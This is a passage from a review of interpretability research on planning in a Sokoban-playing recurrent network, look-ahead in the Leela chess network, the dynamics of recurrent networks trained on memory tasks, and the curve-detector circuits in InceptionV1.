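The researchers tested pruning separately. On one 20 × 20 level, the network extended a path back from the target until it hit a wall, then withdrew it and found another route. When the researchers made the negative values near that wall positive, the network planned a path straight through it. They then used 512 levels to collect cases in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term channels, where competition between directions also produces negative values.

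The account also predicts that the network can choose a longer route over a shorter one. Someone who knew only the scoring rules would expect the opposite, because every move loses points. The path channels don't measure length, and according to the account, short routes normally win because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore started the network with two routes partly drawn, one 13 squares long and the other seven, each lacking its last two squares. The network chose the longer one, whose values were stronger when it reached the target. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. This is Prediction-grade evidence, though from a single level.

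### Larger boards

In a more ambitious test, the researchers scaled up the weights. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but its kernels can slide over a board of any size. Only the output layers need a fixed size, so the researchers replaced them with a small probe that reads off the next move. The network solved the level with the dead end at 20 × 20 but failed at 30 × 30 and 40 × 40, because the path faded after 10 to 15 squares.

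If fading is the problem, stronger kernels should solve it. In the example above, a weight of 0.8 reduces a value to 0.035 after 15 squares. Multiplying the weight by 1.2 gives 0.96, which leaves 0.54 after 15 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 1.12, which makes the value grow with every square. The real network has further non-linear steps that limit such growth, but it behaved similarly. With its weights scaled by 1.2, it solved the 40 × 40 level. It also solved zig-zag levels up to 25 × 25, compared with 15 × 15 before.

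The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but in the appendix the network solved the 40 × 40 level with a factor of 1.2 and failed with 1.4. At 1.4, the plan got stuck in a loop and values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The main text also describes scaling the path-extension kernels. According to the appendix, the researchers scaled all the kernels that maintain the hidden state, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The result supports the diagnosis that paths fade, but it is weaker evidence that the extension kernels alone are responsible.

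### Other training runs

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated part of the analysis on four more DRC(3,3) networks, trained from different random seeds. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 channels that predict box or player movements in each network, compared with 38 in the original. All four had short-term and long-term channels and similar extension kernels, and most showed the pattern of competition between directions. In the original network, this pattern was in place after 19 million moves of training, less than 1% of the total.

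So the mechanism recurs across seeds more consistently than the choice of frequencies in modular addition. But the evidence is mostly structural. The automatic labels agreed only moderately with the manual ones on the original network (an F1 score of 73.7%, where 100% is perfect agreement), and the researchers do not report repeating the ablations or edits on the new networks.

### What the account leaves out

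The paper calls its result a partial reverse-engineering. It leaves 21 channels unlabeled and cannot explain how the network switches between boxes. The player sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another, and returns to the first to save steps. Moving an obstacle or the player by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

The labelled channels are also only partly explained. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's values from the board and the moves that followed. Their predictions had an average correlation with the real values of 66% for box channels, 48% for the 29 combined channels and 40% for the unlabelled ones. They treat these figures as lower bounds because a simple fit cannot capture plans that the network considered and dropped. Even so, the predictions for half of the path channels were only slightly better than those for the unlabelled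 channels.

The kernels are also less tidy than the small board suggests. The clean patterns are averages over many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from them, often because the pattern is shifted or has an extra square or two. The analysis largely ignores a second store of memory, the cell state. Replacing its contents with their average at the start of each move reduced the solve rate by about 21%, so the network uses something that the analysis leaves out.

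Whether the process counts as search is also disputed. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this. The later paper shows two routes existing side by side and competing, and it calls the network a "mesa-optimizer", a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning. This evidence does not yet fully meet the 2024 definition, because the network compares routes by their strength, and the experiment with the 13-square route shows that strength is a poor measure of how many points a route will earn.

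### Does the grid make this network easy to read?

The DRC's architecture almost certainly makes it easier to interpret. Every layer keeps the shape of the board, so researchers know where to look for information about a square. Each kernel is applied at every square, so they need to interpret it only once. Features also correspond well to single channels, unlike in the rotated parity network described at the start, where every feature was spread across several entries. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the hidden state, and each interpretable feature they found was already represented about as well or better by a single channel.

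Finding a plan inside the network is much easier than explaining how the network builds it. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, without the answers or web access. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 original findings. They did best on what probes can read from the network and worse on how plans form and how to change them. They missed that the network builds paths from both ends.

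Bush and colleagues found similar maps of plans in three related networks: a DRC with one layer that runs nine times per move, a DRC with nine layers that run once per move, and a ResNet, which is a convolutional network with no memory between moves. In the ResNet, the plan improves from layer to layer instead of from run to run. The researchers had to make their edits four times stronger to steer the player in the ResNet and the nine-layer DRC. Nobody has traced the kernels in these three networks as closely, so they may use different algorithms even though their maps are similar.

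All of these networks are convolutional. Guez and colleagues also trained a recurrent network without a grid, which still solved 74% of levels, but none of these studies looked for a plan inside it. Researchers have reported look-ahead in a network that plays chess. A chess piece can cross the board in one move, so a kernel that reaches only neighbouring squares would be less useful there.

Networks can learn different mechanisms for different grid tasks. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a forum post about the work that led to the Sokoban studies, describes a network that eliminates dead ends until only the route remains. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the player collects food while ghosts chase them, and found little sign of the player map that had worked in Sokoban. A map limited to the next 16 moves was easier to decode. The network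 seemed to plan towards a nearby target, such as a power pill, and to change large parts of its plan as it went. Bush and colleagues concluded that their probes were detecting only correlates of what the network actually used.

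## Does a chess network look ahead, and does it act on what it finds?

Researchers have looked for planning in a network from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, a strong open-source chess engine. The network is a transformer, so its attention heads can carry information between any two squares in one step, unlike the Sokoban network's kernels.

Leela normally uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without this search, so that it picked a move from a position in a single pass. They wanted to know whether it had learned to look ahead internally or relied on rules of thumb about the current position. The network plays well even without search. A bot using a slightly smaller Leela network reached ratings above 2600 on the website Lichess, far better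 than most amateurs but below the best human players.

The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each, and it keeps one vector for every square of the board. To score a move, it combines the final vectors of the squares where the piece starts and lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves in the vectors of the squares involved.

In earlier work, Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, to see whether it represented human concepts such as king safety. They took the definitions from Stockfish 8, a conventional engine with a hand-written formula for each concept (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). Such probes provide evidence at the Readout grade. King safety is also a property of the current position, so a network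 could represent it without considering any future move.

### A knight sacrifice on g6

Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the first player's second turn. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave each of the player's moves in that line a probability of at least 50% and a much smaller network gave each of those moves 10% or less. The small network also had to assign a high probability to the opponent's reply, so that the line was nearly forced. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

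In one position, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight to g6.

Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move for Leela but barely affected the small network's choices. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations for one square at a time with those from the altered board. In the knight puzzle, the changed square was h6. Patching h6 had the largest effect in the early layers, as expected, because the two inputs differ only there. h4 became important in the middle layers, and g6 in the late layers.

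They measured the effects in log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the correct move. Across all the puzzles, patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they also patched the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

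The information on h4 has to reach g6 to influence the first move, and one attention head seems to carry much of it. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other square. In this head, L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), the largest of the 4,096 weights often links the first move's landing square to the third's. Setting that one weight to zero did more damage than zeroing the other 4,095 together, and it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

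Other heads follow the movements of particular pieces. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that attend along knight moves, 27 along bishop moves and 29 along rook moves. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of the square where it lands. They left the link to its starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move but had more difficulty working out its consequences. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, made little difference.

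Finally, they trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from the activations. Given the first move's landing square, *t*, it scores every square *y* as

(U h_y) · (V h_t) + c

where h_y and h_t are the two squares' activations and U, V and *c* are learned. The probe was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for probes trained on a randomly initialised copy of Leela. However, the puzzles are nearly forced, and Leela solves all of them, so the 92% does not show how often the network foresees its next turn in ordinary play.

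The patching and ablation results are good evidence at the Effect grade, but they depend heavily on the choice of puzzles. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were much weaker in the remaining 17%, where the single weight in L12H12 mattered less than the rest of the head. Jenner and colleagues could not explain why the square of the opponent's reply had little effect when the first move landed on a different square.

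The chess researchers acknowledge that they studied unusually tactical positions, followed only one line of play and did not work out the algorithm. Researchers can trace many of the weights that extend a path in the Sokoban network, but the chess study identifies only some of the squares and attention heads involved in looking ahead.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network on longer sequences of moves and sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight sacrifice is a "112" puzzle, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a "123" puzzle, the three moves land on three different squares.

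The network handles these groups differently. L12H12 was the most important head in 112 puzzles but had a smaller role in the other groups, and no single head mattered much in 123 puzzles. L12H12 had more influence when the line ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, had more when it did not. The name "the look-ahead head" therefore fits L12H12 only in some kinds of position.

In most groups of puzzles, patching the landing square of the fifth move (the player's third) affected the network's choice of first move. The effect was strong in 11223 puzzles, where the player sacrifices a piece twice, and almost absent in 11233 puzzles. In some groups, L12H12 carried information back from the fifth move's square as well as the third's, which suggests that the network reuses part of the mechanism at different look-ahead depths.

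Cruz also reports look-ahead to the seventh move, but the evidence is weak. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network. Cruz says the seventh move is probably near the network's limit.

To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it gave substantial probability to two first moves, each with a clear continuation. Only about 600 of Lichess's four million puzzles qualified. Patching the first move of one line raised the probability of the other, but this is nearly automatic because the probabilities must add up to one. Patching the third move of one line also often raised the probability of the other line's first move, which is more informative. The network therefore seems to use information about both continuations when it chooses a move.

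This does not show that the network compares where the two lines lead and picks the better one. The groups of puzzles were small, with 36 to 111 in each, and Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching. For example, a network might have learned that a knight sacrifice is promising when a rook can reach a certain square. It would then need information about that square but would not have to work through the moves in order.

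### Finding the right move and dropping it

All these experiments on single lines used puzzles that Leela could solve. Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles it got wrong, and used a technique called the logit lens to see which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They ran the network up to a given layer, set the contributions of all later attention heads and MLPs to zero, and passed the result to the usual output stage. They kept the later layers' rescaling steps because Leela's output stage normally receives activations that have gone through them.

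When these early readouts played chess in a tournament, their ratings rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13, compared with 2,268 for the complete network. But the readouts revealed what Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, which the network solves at some intermediate layer and then gets wrong in its final output.

In one example, Black can force checkmate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen, and every other move loses. The table shows the probabilities the network gives to that capture and to the move it finally ranks highest, a queen retreat to c8.

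| Readout | Queen takes on f1 | Queen to c8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 0.01% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. Among these hard puzzles, the network dropped the correct answer in about 27% of the cases where some layer had found it. This is less common in an ordinary mix of puzzles. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000, and the study's figures imply that about 450 were forgotten, roughly two in five of its failures.

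An early layer can also favour the correct move without looking ahead. The queen capture already ranked first at layer 0, probably because the early layers tend to favour captures of any kind. With 15 readouts before the final output, some will also pick the correct move by chance. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and zeroing the single weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The probe reached 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

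They also tested whether the intermediate answer depended on look-ahead, using 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the link in head L12H12 and the corresponding link in head L13H3 removed the correct move from first place in 44.4% of these puzzles. Cutting a different link in each head did so in 7.5%. Look-ahead may matter in more cases than this, because the information can take other routes. The test shows that the network "computes the correct tactical solution" in a substantial share of these puzzles, but it does not support the paper's broader statement that this happens in forgotten puzzles generally.

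This shows that a network can carry out a computation without acting on the result. In the queen puzzle, zeroing the L12H12 link lowered the final probability of the winning capture from 5.8% to 1.0%. Look-ahead was therefore still making the right move more likely, but other parts of the network had a stronger effect in favour of a different move. An ablation can show that a component affects the output even when that component doesn't determine which answer ranks first. Predicting Leela's moves from its look-ahead alone would give wrong answers on such puzzles, and the same could happen with any network where several computations contribute to one output.

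### Why the network prefers the safer move

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to "safety priors", learned preferences for cautious play that suit most positions but not these. The puzzles fit this explanation, since 87.3% of the solutions in the forgotten set involve a sacrifice, and the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last layer's attention heads, so the MLP that follows them must have displaced it.

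To measure caution, they used Stockfish's formulas again. They calculated how much each legal move would change the score for a concept such as king safety, then averaged the changes, weighted by a layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, the layer's average is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 10 = 11. In ordinary games, the later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and put less weight on creating threats.

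They then steered the activations at layer 13 to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which they had not used to choose the steering strength. On the general set, the steered network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

The results support the explanation but don't isolate the cause of the override. With the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering does more than restore forgotten answers. Tactical puzzles often reward aggression, so making almost any cautious player more aggressive might improve its score. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't described how the network implements the priors. They found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks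 but ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one network.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar example in BT4, a newer Leela network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, they replaced its MLPs with transcoders and its attention layers with a sparse equivalent so they could trace features through the whole network. In a position where White's queen can give checkmate immediately, the network gave the mating move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. By removing features one at a time, they traced the mistake to features that overvalued the defensive role of the pawn on g2. This supports the idea that caution can outweigh a winning attack, although the evidence comes from a detailed study of one position.

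The training objective does not seem to explain why the network misses the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles. Leela's network is trained to match the share of attempts a search gives each move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran this search on the puzzles, the correct move got the most attempts in 99.4% of them. The network would probably have learned to play these moves if it had seen such positions often enough in training.

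Removing the final layer would not solve the problem either. The readout just before that layer gives the correct first move in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which would recover about 3,800. But it gives the correct first move in only 76.7% of the puzzles that the complete network solves, so the shortened network would fail about 5,500 of those.

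## Do recurrent networks of different designs settle on the same dynamics?

The Sokoban and chess studies each examined one network closely and then checked a few related networks. Researchers can train thousands of small recurrent networks on the same simple task and compare them all. Neuroscientists, who have done much of this work, use such networks as models of how brain circuits might support memory or decision-making, so they need to know whether another training run would have produced a different model.

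### Finding where the activity comes to rest

A recurrent network with 100 units has 100 activations at any moment, so its state is a point in 100-dimensional space that moves over time. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed explaining this movement by finding the fixed points, where it stops. A fixed point is stable, or an attractor, if all nearby states move towards it. A saddle is a fixed point that attracts states along some directions and repels them along others.

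One of their examples, with only two variables, can serve as a one-bit memory:

dx/dt = (1 − x²)y

dy/dt = x/2 − y

The fixed points, where both rates of change are zero, are (1, 0.5), (−1, −0.5) and (0, 0). Very close to each one, a linear approximation describes the movement well. In this approximation, small disturbances die away in every direction around the first two points, so these attractors can store a 1 and a 0. The point (0, 0) is a saddle, where disturbances grow along one direction and shrink along the line y = −1.37x. This line is roughly the boundary between states that end up at 1 and states that end up at 0.

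Suppose the memory holds a 0 and an input pulse suddenly raises x while y stays at −0.5. The line passes through y = −0.5 at x = 0.37, so a pulse that takes x beyond 0.37 should flip the bit, and a smaller one should have no lasting effect. The exact threshold is about 0.35, so the linear approximation at a single point predicts the memory's response quite accurately.

Trained networks are too complicated to solve by hand, so Sussillo and Barak searched numerically for points where the network's state stops or moves very slowly. At the slow points, the state drifts so little during a task that it is effectively still.

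They applied this to a 1,000-unit network trained on the 3-bit flip-flop task. Each of three inputs occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1, and each of three outputs has to show the sign of the last pulse on its own input. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors at the corners of a rough cube, one for each combination of signs, and most of the others were saddles between them. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse, the network's state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to the next corner.

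A network that adds up evidence must be able to store any value, not just one of eight. It can do this with a line attractor, a row of fixed or slow points along which each new input pushes the state. In the linear approximation, each time step multiplies the activity along a given direction by a number called an eigenvalue. Over 30 steps, an eigenvalue of 1 preserves a stored total, 0.99 keeps 74% of it, and 0.9 keeps 4%.

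### The same fixed points in different designs

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested whether such structures depend on the network's design. They used four types of recurrent cell. The simplest, the vanilla cell, recomputes all its activations at every step. The other three (UGRNN, GRU and LSTM) have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. They combined these cells with two activation functions (ReLU and tanh), three sizes, four strengths of regularisation and 30 seeds, giving 2,880 networks per task.

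The tasks were the 3-bit flip-flop, producing a sine wave at a requested frequency, and context-dependent integration, in which the network adds up one of two noisy inputs and ignores the other.

The researchers compared the geometry of the networks' representations using SVCCA, which finds the linear transformations that best align the main components of two networks' activity, then averages the correlations between the aligned components. They also reduced each flip-flop network to a graph of its fixed points, with arrows giving the probability that a state released near one point ends up at another. This graph stays the same when the cube is stretched or bent, although the geometry changes.

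The networks clustered by cell type and activation function when compared by geometry, but the flip-flop graphs were nearly the same for every design. In the sine-wave task, networks of all types had one fixed point for each requested frequency, and the linear approximation around that point predicted an oscillation at about that frequency. In the integration task, they all had approximate line attractors.

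On average, SVCCA similarity was higher between trained and untrained ReLU networks than between trained ReLU and trained tanh networks. This suggests that geometry can be a poor indicator of what a network has learned.

In the integration task, the arrangement of fixed points still varied with the activation function. Vanilla networks stored the total along a single direction with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas gated networks spread it over many directions. The graph comparison requires equal numbers of fixed points, so the team excluded flip-flop networks with an unusual number. These were less than 10% of the total, but they might have been the clearest exceptions to the common pattern. As with modular addition, the networks are similar at an abstract level but carry out the computation differently.

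### Motifs that several tasks share

*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) studies what happens when one network learns 15 tasks. In MemoryPro, the network sees an angle, remembers it through a delay, and responds in that direction when a "wait" signal turns off. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. An extra rule input indicates the current task.

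During the delay, the network's state rests on a ring of fixed points, with a position for each angle. When the wait signal turns off, the ring rotates into directions that affect the output. To test whether two tasks use the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues gradually changed the rule input from one task's value to the other's and followed the fixed points. They counted the structure as shared if the points moved smoothly, without appearing or vanishing. They call such reusable structures dynamical motifs. Several tasks involving memory of an angle shared a ring, and two tasks involving memory of a category shared a pair of attractors.

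To test the motifs, the researchers grouped the units of one 128-unit network by the parts of each task in which their activity varied most, then lesioned (silenced) one group at a time. Silencing the group active in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response, because the ring no longer rotated towards the output. Silencing a group linked to "anti" tasks disrupted MemoryAnti but left the fixed points of MemoryPro almost unchanged.

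These results support the idea that different motifs depend on different units, at least in this network. The boundaries between groups were partly arbitrary, and for two of the six lesions the team silenced two neighbouring groups together. The method also depends on the activation function. In tanh networks, whose activations can be negative, tasks clustered similarly, but the clusters did not correspond to separate groups of units, much like the features in the rotated parity network.

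To test a prediction of this account, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on two tasks that together contain the motifs MemoryAnti requires, froze the weights, and then trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as quickly as networks that had already learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the "anti" motif learned it much more slowly.

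Motifs appeared in every design tested, including larger networks without noise, although the exact configuration of fixed points varied. But each network reused motifs across tasks it had learned together, so this doesn't show that networks trained separately on different tasks would learn the same motifs. Brains may also reuse components across tasks. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that monkeys switching between three related tasks represented shared information in the same subspaces of neural activity.

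### Solutions that ordinary training misses

It would be easy to conclude that memory tasks require attractors. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, show that they don't. They trained 40 ordinary networks on each of three tasks (the flip-flop, context-dependent integration and MemoryPro), and these networks consistently learned the familiar attractors. They then trained new networks to minimise

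task error + λ × (how well the new network's activity predicts an ordinary network's)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term leaves out activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must agree there.

The new networks stored information in changing, often oscillating activity. In the first one trained on the flip-flop task, none of the eight output states had a stable fixed point. The new networks usually performed slightly worse than ordinary networks under the training conditions, but one did considerably better on MemoryPro trials that combined heavy noise with a long delay.

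A follow-up, *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026), suggests why ordinary training finds attractors. It analyses a linear network that receives a number and must reproduce it after a delay. Unless the delay is very short, the solution with the smallest weights holds the number along a single persistent direction, much like a line attractor. Gradient descent from small initial weights tends towards a similar solution.

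Minimising total activity instead favours passing the signal through a chain of directions, which keeps the signal small for most of the delay and makes it grow just before the network uses it. With N units, total activity cannot be lower than τ/N, and a suitable chain comes within a factor of about π of that limit. These low-activity networks are more sensitive to noise. As in the parity network, the directions in which their activity varies most differ from those that most affect the output.

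Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms if its settings change. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained small networks to stay silent for a set time and then respond. With low learning rates, the networks tended to use slow points, which delay the network's state on its way to the response. With higher ones, they tended to use a limit cycle, a closed loop that the state keeps going around. The two mechanisms look the same during a trial, but afterwards a network with a limit cycle responds again and again. Requiring just 30 milliseconds of silence after the response made limit cycles much more common.

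In a simplified model, the highest learning rate at which slow points can form falls with the fourth to fifth power of the delay. Doubling the delay therefore lowers this limit by a factor of 16 to 32. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not have seen such an effect in their 2019 study, because they picked the best-performing learning rate for each design.

On some tasks, networks differ even without such changes. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that only some networks trained on a simple arithmetic task stored information in the timing of oscillations, while others learned different solutions. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to produce several brain-like rhythms. In most runs, the units behind the theta rhythm were largely separate from those behind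 the other rhythms, but runs varied in how the other rhythms shared units and how the networks switched between rhythms.

### What makes solutions more alike

Solution degeneracy is how much networks differ when they solve the same task equally well. Huang, Singh and colleagues measured it in 3,400 networks trained on four tasks, usually with 50 seeds for each setting (*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2024).

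To compare dynamics, the researchers fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next state from its recent ones, then measured how far apart two networks' rules were after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. To compare weights, they matched up the units of two networks as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

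| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Stronger regularisation | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning here means how much training changes the random internal representations a network starts with. Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding parallel copies of the same problem, lengthening the delay or requiring an extra output. The result for dynamics fits the contravariance principle, Cao and Yamins's proposal that harder tasks have fewer workable solutions.

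Huang and colleagues found the effect of size while holding the strength of feature learning constant. In a standard set-up, wider networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics less alike. The weights column is also hard to interpret, because doubling every weight in two networks doubles the measured distance between them. Harder tasks and stronger feature learning move weights further from their starting values, while regularisation shrinks them, so some of the differences may reflect the size of the weights rather than their pattern.

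The dynamics of networks trained from different seeds still differed roughly ten times as much as two samples of activity from the same network. This held even for flip-flop networks, which suggests that networks with the same arrangement of fixed points can still vary considerably. Huang and colleagues used vanilla cells almost throughout, but they also tested GRUs on the sine-wave task and found the same effect of task difficulty.

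Stronger feature learning made the networks' dynamics more similar on the training task, but it also made their errors on longer trials more varied, possibly because the networks had overfitted. Turner and Dabholkar (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, also found that testing networks beyond their training conditions revealed differences between solutions. Testing whether two networks share a mechanism therefore requires comparing them on unfamiliar inputs as well.

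## What circuits have been found in image models?

Between about 2018 and 2021, a group based mainly at OpenAI studied one image model, InceptionV1, almost unit by unit, whereas the recurrent-network studies compared thousands of networks but traced few individual weights. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network from 2014 that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Each of its units is a detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.

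### Ten units that detect curves

In an early layer called mixed3b, ten units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each prefers curves facing a different way. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months checking that these units detect curves and not something that often accompanies them, such as clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that most strongly activate one of the units.

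The researchers first adjusted the pixels of an image until a unit fired as strongly as possible. The result was always a curve, even when they rewarded the procedure for producing varied images.

Next they looked at how one of the ten units responds to real photographs, and found that it fires in only 11% of cases. Cammarata sorted more than 800 pieces of photographs by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. When the unit fired strongly, which was rare, the image nearly always contained a curve of the right kind. Weighted by how strongly the unit fired, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of its total output, and the other two groups made up the remaining 45%. The team attributes this 45% to labelling errors and noisy images, and it found faint curves in many of these cases by visualising what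 had made the unit fire. That is plausible, but the evidence that the unit detects curves is still stronger than the evidence that it has no second function.

Drawings allowed more controlled tests. Some simple drawn curves produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour and brightness made little difference. As the researchers rotated a curve, one detector gradually stopped firing and the next started. A sharp corner activated a detector somewhat if one arm lined up with the curve it detects, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. Barely visible changes in a curve's angle or radius sometimes shifted the response by several standard deviations.

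### Reading the algorithm from the weights

InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors over several layers. The first layers detect small edges and stripes, and later ones combine these into lines and then into small curves. The units in mixed3b combine lines and small curves into larger curves. At each stage, the positive weights are arranged in the shape that the new unit detects. An arch detector, for instance, responds to horizontal lines at the top of the arch and sloping lines at its sides.

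Olah and colleagues show this in the connections between early and full curve detectors. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights. The weights along the curve are positive if the two detectors prefer curves facing the same way and negative if they prefer curves facing opposite ways.

In a simplified version, an arch detector takes input from an early arch detector and an early bowl detector at five squares that form an arch. At each square, the weight is 1 for the early arch detector and −1 for the early bowl detector. The bias is −0.5. Early detectors also respond weakly to upside-down curves, here with 0.3 instead of 1. An arch covering all five squares gives 5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 3. A bowl whose base crosses three of the squares gives 0.9 − 3 − 0.5 = −2.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. Without the negative weights, the bowl would give 0.4 and the arch detector would fire incorrectly. This probably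 explains why the curve detectors in the layer before mixed3b respond weakly to upside-down curves while those in mixed3b do not.

The weights rotate with each detector's preferred direction, so explaining one detector largely explains the other nine. This keeps the explanation short, even though the full circuit has around 50,000 weights.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their description of the curve-detection algorithm by using it to set a network's weights by hand, without training. For drawn curves, the hand-built units responded much like the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations, though they worked less well with colour and texture.

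This test is strict because a vague or mistaken description would be unlikely to produce a working detector, and few other studies of trained networks include one as strict. It shows that the described algorithm is enough to detect curves. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm comes from the trained weights, which also include many smaller connections that nobody has explained.

### Units with several meanings

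Olah and colleagues traced some higher-level circuits in less detail. In one, separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and later units respond to heads facing either way. In another, a unit detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a unit devoted to cars.

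This is the essay's main example of superposition. The network can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as they rarely appear in the same place. But superposition makes circuits much harder to read. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight may stand for 25 different connections.

Superposition seems to affect the curve detectors too. The ten units leave two large gaps in the directions they cover, and the same layer contains "double curve" units that respond to curves in two quite different directions. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on five early layers. Some SAE features closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the missing directions.

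One double curve unit split mainly into three features: a left curve, a right curve and a remaining double curve. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties on feature activity. As the penalty rose, the double curve feature weakened and the left and right curve features strengthened. Other units split sensibly, too. For example, a unit that detected boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur boundary detector.

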